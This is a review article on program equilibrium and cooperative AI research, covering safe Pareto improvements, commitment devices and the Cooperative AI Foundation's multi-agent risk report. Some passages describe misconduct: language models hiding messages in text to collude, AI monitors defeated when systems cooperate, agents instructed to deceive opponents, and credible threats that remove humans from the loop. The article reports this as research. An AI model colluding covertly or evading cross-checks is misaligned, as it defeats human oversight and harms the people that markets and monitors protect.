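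They prove that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so cooperation can be stable, but so can unfair arrangements in which one agent periodically exploits the other. The equivalence also holds from the point of view of an agent that doesn't know whether it is real or simulated. This fills part of the gap in the 2023 agenda, because the agents are themselves the rational players. However, the agents need a joint simulation device and simulations they can't distinguish from reality.

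### More than two programs

εGroundedFairBot has trouble with a third player. If each program simulates both of the others, every run starts up to two more, and the chain becomes a tree that usually keeps growing. With ε at 1%, Cooper and colleagues' formula gives only about a 1% chance that the programs ever finish.

In their solution, each program first draws a random "time step", which limits how deep its simulations can go. It then simulates the other programs with random numbers chosen to put them on earlier steps. A program on the first step acts without simulating any others, so the process ends. If all the programs can also read a shared sequence of random numbers, a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's holds.

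Without shared random numbers they can't always do so. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to run off with more gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs can each detect this at most three quarters of the time, and they do so independently, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The first pirate then averages more than 10.6 pieces, which is better than the 10 from cooperating, so the agreement doesn't hold.

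Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions about halting, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here. Tennenholtz's text comparison can, because a deviation shows up in the code itself. Simulation is more robust to differences in wording, but it supports fewer agreements.

### Improving a game without predicting it

Even if programs can sustain any reasonable agreement, the players still need a way to choose one. Before they wrote the agenda, Oesterheld and Conitzer had proposed safe Pareto improvements to get around this problem. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how players instruct their delegates that leaves every player at least as well off, however the delegates would have played the original game.

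The main example of Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. An unarmed country does badly against an armed one, so both arm, which leaves these payoffs:

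| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand, they go to war. The parliaments don't know how likely that is, and may not be able to agree on a compromise without knowing. But they can tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The commissions then face the same table and should make the same choices, but a clash without armies is really worth 1 to each country.

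Oesterheld and Conitzer deliberately avoid assuming how the commissions will play, but the game's symmetric equilibrium illustrates the size of the gain. In that equilibrium, each country makes a demand a quarter of the time, so they fight one time in sixteen. Replacing the war raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

This arrangement depends on program equilibrium. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to play the modified game if the other parliament's instructions are analogous, and otherwise to make its demand with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for every safe Pareto improvement, some program equilibrium can implement it, provided that the default gives each player at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. Unusually, their programs can contain the command "play this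 game", which a capable representative carries out. The players still need to agree on which instructions count as analogous, so some of the copy-checker's problem remains.

The argument also assumes that the representatives never choose an action that another action always beats, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because people often coordinate using labels or context that a payoff table leaves out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context belongs in the description of the game, but they assume there is no such context.

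*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to program games. Each program has a default way of playing, and if the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs "renegotiate" to one that is better for both.

### Commitments that outsiders can check

Delegation is difficult in practice because Bobbesia has to know that Aliceland's commission is following its altered instructions, which requires a good view of how the commission makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for promises that others can check just by watching what the players do.

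One method is a token game. Two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. By default, two announcements give them 2 each, one navy gives its owner 5 and the other country 0, and two navies give −10 each. Before acting, each country secretly writes its choice on paper, and then both reveal their papers. They have already agreed which real actions will follow from each pair of papers, using public coin flips where the agreement calls for chance. The agreement turns every original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 2 becomes 3.2, 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. The game keeps the same structure, so each country should write down what it would otherwise have done, and neither can end up worse off.

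Players in a token game don't have to read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld count program games as a related form of checkable commitment, but courts or reputation could enforce a token game between people. This strand of the lab's work has therefore moved back towards methods that suit humans. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), by Oesterheld and Conitzer, goes further by considering a third party who decides which game others will play. In some cases, that party can tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how the players will play either one.

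In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games that also let players pay each other made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

They also propose bringing in an outsider. In one version of Chicken, the two drivers lose 18 units in total if they crash and gain 6 in total otherwise. The drivers agree to avoid the real crash, but to pay an outsider 24 if both write "dare" in the token game. In the equilibrium where each dares with probability 1/6, their expected payment is 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 of a unit. If the outsider pays them that amount up front, their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, while their incentives in the token game stay the same.

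Most of these methods leave the players with several possible improvements, and they may disagree about which is best. In the random games, payments tended to make this bargaining problem harder because they let players shift gains from one to the other.

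## Where does the foundation place it now?

The foundation now treats program equilibrium as one of many possible remedies for problems that can arise when AI agents interact. In the foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) mention it in four places, mostly for a sentence or two, and say it has no practical applications yet.

The report's 44 authors include Conitzer, Oesterheld, Kovařík and Clifton, so its brief treatment of program equilibrium can't be due to unfamiliarity with the research. According to a note on the first page, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, and the contributors don't necessarily speak for the foundation. The report is still a good guide to the foundation's thinking, because its lead author, Lewis Hammond, is the foundation's research director.

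### How the report is built

Hammond and colleagues first sort failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure between agents with the same goal. In one experiment, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on an American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

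Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers keeping prices high together.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors behind these failures. Program equilibrium comes up under two of them, "information asymmetries" and "commitment and trust". The other five are network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency (a group with goals or abilities that no member has alone), and multi-agent security. In their 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues asked which capabilities agents need to cooperate, and commitment was one of them. Because Hammond and colleagues ask how things go wrong, they treat commitment partly as a hazard.

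### Four mentions

All four passages cite Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, though none uses the name "program equilibrium". The first appears under the topic of conflict, where Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could build trust through new kinds of credible commitment and mutual transparency. They add that many of the results are "still very much theoretical in nature".

Under information asymmetries, they cite program equilibrium among mechanisms that use special features of AI agents. Under commitment and trust, they write that autonomous agents might themselves serve as commitment devices, because an agent can carry out a promise with conditions too complicated to cover easily in a contract.

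The fullest passage, "Mutual Simulation and Transparency", is the last of five research directions under commitment and trust. Reading an agent's code or running it in a simulation could reveal what it will do, whereas monitoring and reputation only cover what it has already done. Hammond and colleagues think this could reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but want more research on versions that are practical to run. They don't say they ranked the list, so last place may not mean lowest priority. The executive summary also includes "the potential transparency of AI agents" among the promising directions. Still, code reading shares a paragraph with simulation here, while Conitzer and Oesterheld gave it its own section.

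### Proofs that make themselves true

Hammond and colleagues cite Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) for the remark about practical applications. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* is a theoretical paper about programs that try to prove things about each other. One program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Another, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Both search only for proofs of at most *k* characters.

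It is hard to guess what happens when either program meets a copy of itself. A proof about the copy seems to require a proof about the copy's search for a proof, and so on forever. If both searches fail, two CUPODs will cooperate and two DUPOCs will defect. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% expected defection.

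If *k* is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. If there were a short proof that both DUPOCs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, such a proof exists, and the programs find it. The same argument shows that two CUPODs defect.

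DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it avoids the small loss that εGroundedFairBot incurs. But its search for a proof takes a lot of computation. The simplest version tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try likely proofs first, and would finish in a fraction of a second if the right one were at the top of its list. They conjecture that two DUPOCs can reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, but list this as one of their ten open problems.

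This supports Hammond and colleagues' remark only indirectly. Critch and colleagues prove theorems and don't survey applications, and their 2022 paper can't show that nobody had found an application by 2025. The remark is probably right anyway. Proponents are still asking whether the approach will run on a home computer, so it is some way from practical use, and Conitzer and Oesterheld's charitable funds were hypothetical too.

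### Agents with secrets

The program games described so far assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends them to players with private information. Hammond and colleagues cite this paper in their discussion of information asymmetries.

Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share, and they go to war if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong Country 2 would refuse, leading to a war that harms both countries.

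Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more from one on the other place. It therefore won't launch a sneak attack if both places are equally likely to be the weak point, but it will once it knows which one is. So Country 2 keeps the inspectors out, even though this leads to war.

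Country 2 can avoid this problem by disclosing its secrets only if Country 1 has bound itself to an agreed settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem showing that devices that can make such conditional disclosures can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Without such devices, efficiency is sometimes impossible because players gain by misreporting what they know. In their setting, disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't lie.

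They also write a program that does this, based on εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability, it discloses its information outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose and play their agreed part. The programs share a source of random numbers so that they all stop simulating at the same time, even when there are many players. A player can gain slightly by submitting a different program, but the possible gain shrinks as ε does.

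An agent's source code may reveal its private information before the agent has agreed to disclose anything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak something. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires, and call this an idealised standard.

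### Credible threats

The dual-use argument is that anything that makes promises credible can make threats credible too. Dafoe and colleagues raised this in 2020 but expected the benefits of cooperation to outweigh the harm. Hammond and colleagues mostly leave the benefits aside and say more about how the harm could arise.

One of their examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Victims are more likely to pay if they believe they will get the data back, so extortion is more profitable for a hacker who can make an honest, binding promise to restore it. Hammond and colleagues also worry that AI-controlled weapons could be used to make threats conditional on complicated demands. Programs are attractive as commitment devices because they can handle such complicated conditions.

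Commitments can also lead to mistakes, because a system bound to retaliate will do so even after a false alarm. Its threat may only be credible if no human can stop it, so anyone who wants to be believed has a reason to take humans out of the decision. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which they describe as automatic and largely irrevocable. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

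They pair it with an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. This case fits the argument less well because the operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it. The problem was misplaced trust rather than an irrevocable commitment.

Hammond and colleagues also mention "commitment races". In Chicken, for example, each driver wants to be the first to commit to going straight, perhaps before finding out what the other has done, and if both commit, they crash. The standard program game leaves out this race because both players submit their programs at the same time. In practice, a company could publish an agent that never backs down and leave its competitors to adapt.

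Commitment can also protect people from threats. As Hammond and colleagues point out, a government may refuse to negotiate with terrorists so that nobody gains by taking hostages. A program could likewise refuse to give in to opponents whose code contains a threat. But refusing can lead to deaths when the threat comes anyway, and Hammond and colleagues don't think it is always obvious which commitments are desirable.

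### What comes before transparency

The four research directions that precede mutual transparency are mostly ways to get trust with less commitment, or with safer kinds of commitment. Hammond and colleagues first propose keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, and cite efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. They admit that a human in the loop doesn't guarantee control, which is the lesson of the 2003 case.

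Next, they want agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. That would make mistakes less dangerous, but a commitment that is easy to renegotiate is less convincing.

They seem more hopeful about institutions. If each agent had a unique identifier, others could look up its past behaviour, and it would have a reputation to protect. An agent could also become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses this caused it and escape punishment. Reputation may therefore favour cooperation over coercion, although it does little to restrain an agent that won't need its reputation again.

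The fourth direction is monitoring that protects privacy. Hammond and colleagues point out that a company could claim to run one agent while running another. Cryptographic methods might let the company prove which model produced an output without revealing everything about the model. They don't connect these methods with code reading, but the methods, like tamper-resistant hardware, could assure Bob that Alice is running the code she showed him.

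### A gap in the discussion of collusion

In their section on collusion, Hammond and colleagues concentrate on pricing algorithms and on language models that hide messages in ordinary text, and never mention mutual transparency as a danger. One of their cases is the German petrol market, where profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

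Those algorithms adjusted to data such as competitors' prices, and reading each other's code could make it even easier to keep prices high. The same worry applies to safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues say many of these methods depend on the systems not cooperating.

The gap may exist because they define collusion as generally secretive, and a regulator could inspect code that is open to everyone. But two companies could show their code only to each other.

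### Tests with language models

Two recent papers test whether language models can cooperate when the rules give selfish players a reason to. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms across six models and four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game, in which each player decides whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Tewolde and Conitzer belong to FOCAL. Without any mechanism, all the models defected throughout.

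Two of the mechanisms are repetition with the same partner and reputation with changing partners. The other two are easiest to see in the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Alice delegates, Bob gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. The mediator works much like the copy-checker, except that it checks whether both players have delegated instead of comparing programs.

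Under the contract mechanism, players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns only 1, while cooperating with a defector earns 2. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediation worked best of the four mechanisms they tested. Cooperation fell drastically when models faced changing partners instead of the same one. They also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common, and this made cooperation under the mechanisms more frequent. They didn't include code reading, perhaps because it isn't in wide use, while they note that all four of the mechanisms they tested are.

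In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) do test how well models read code. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% when random strings replaced all the names.

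That is good, but it still means misjudging about one program in eight, and the task is easier than a real program game because the opponent in the test ignores the strategy's code. Newer models would probably do better.

In the main experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and then played ten rounds of the base game. Over ten generations, the agents rewrote their programs after seeing the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

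The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modelled which types would spread in a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

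The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves. This isn't strong evidence against code reading, because each program played ten rounds and could use the opponent's past moves instead. A one-shot game, which has no past moves, would be a better test. The "approximate program equilibria" in the paper are also weaker than Tennenholtz's concept. They show which of three types of agent survives, but don't rule out another program that could do better.

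### What the foundation pays for

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner thank the Cooperative AI Foundation for funding, so it has supported at least some work on program games. But program equilibrium does not appear in any grant summary the foundation had published by July 2025, including the one for FOCAL. Kleiman-Weiner's grant of $293,574 is for studying how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents, especially through communication. Other grants cover agents' intentions, ways to influence how an opponent learns, and how language models cooperate and negotiate in conversation with people.

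In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation funded work on the dual-use worry, giving Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring AI systems' capacity for coercion. The grant summary makes the same point as Hammond and colleagues, that credible commitments help with both coercion and cooperation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave especially high priority to evaluating what agents can do and tend to do when cooperation is at stake. Caltech's notice of the foundation's call lists six other areas, including "Information Asymmetries and Transparency", where work on agents reading each other's code would fit. Another area is collusion. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes one fellow who will study how agents coordinate covertly and another who will build agents that act as bait to expose collusion.

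In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered a much larger sum, with awards of up to $1 million for research on large populations of agents with different owners. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is a British government research agency. The call's four priorities are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight.

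Under its infrastructure priority, the foundation asks researchers to stress-test "protocols for identity, reputation and commitment". Hammond and colleagues discuss identity and reputation as safeguards before turning to mutual transparency, and the foundation now presents commitment as something to attack and repair. Research on program games could still qualify, for instance by testing whether an agent can show others one program and run another.
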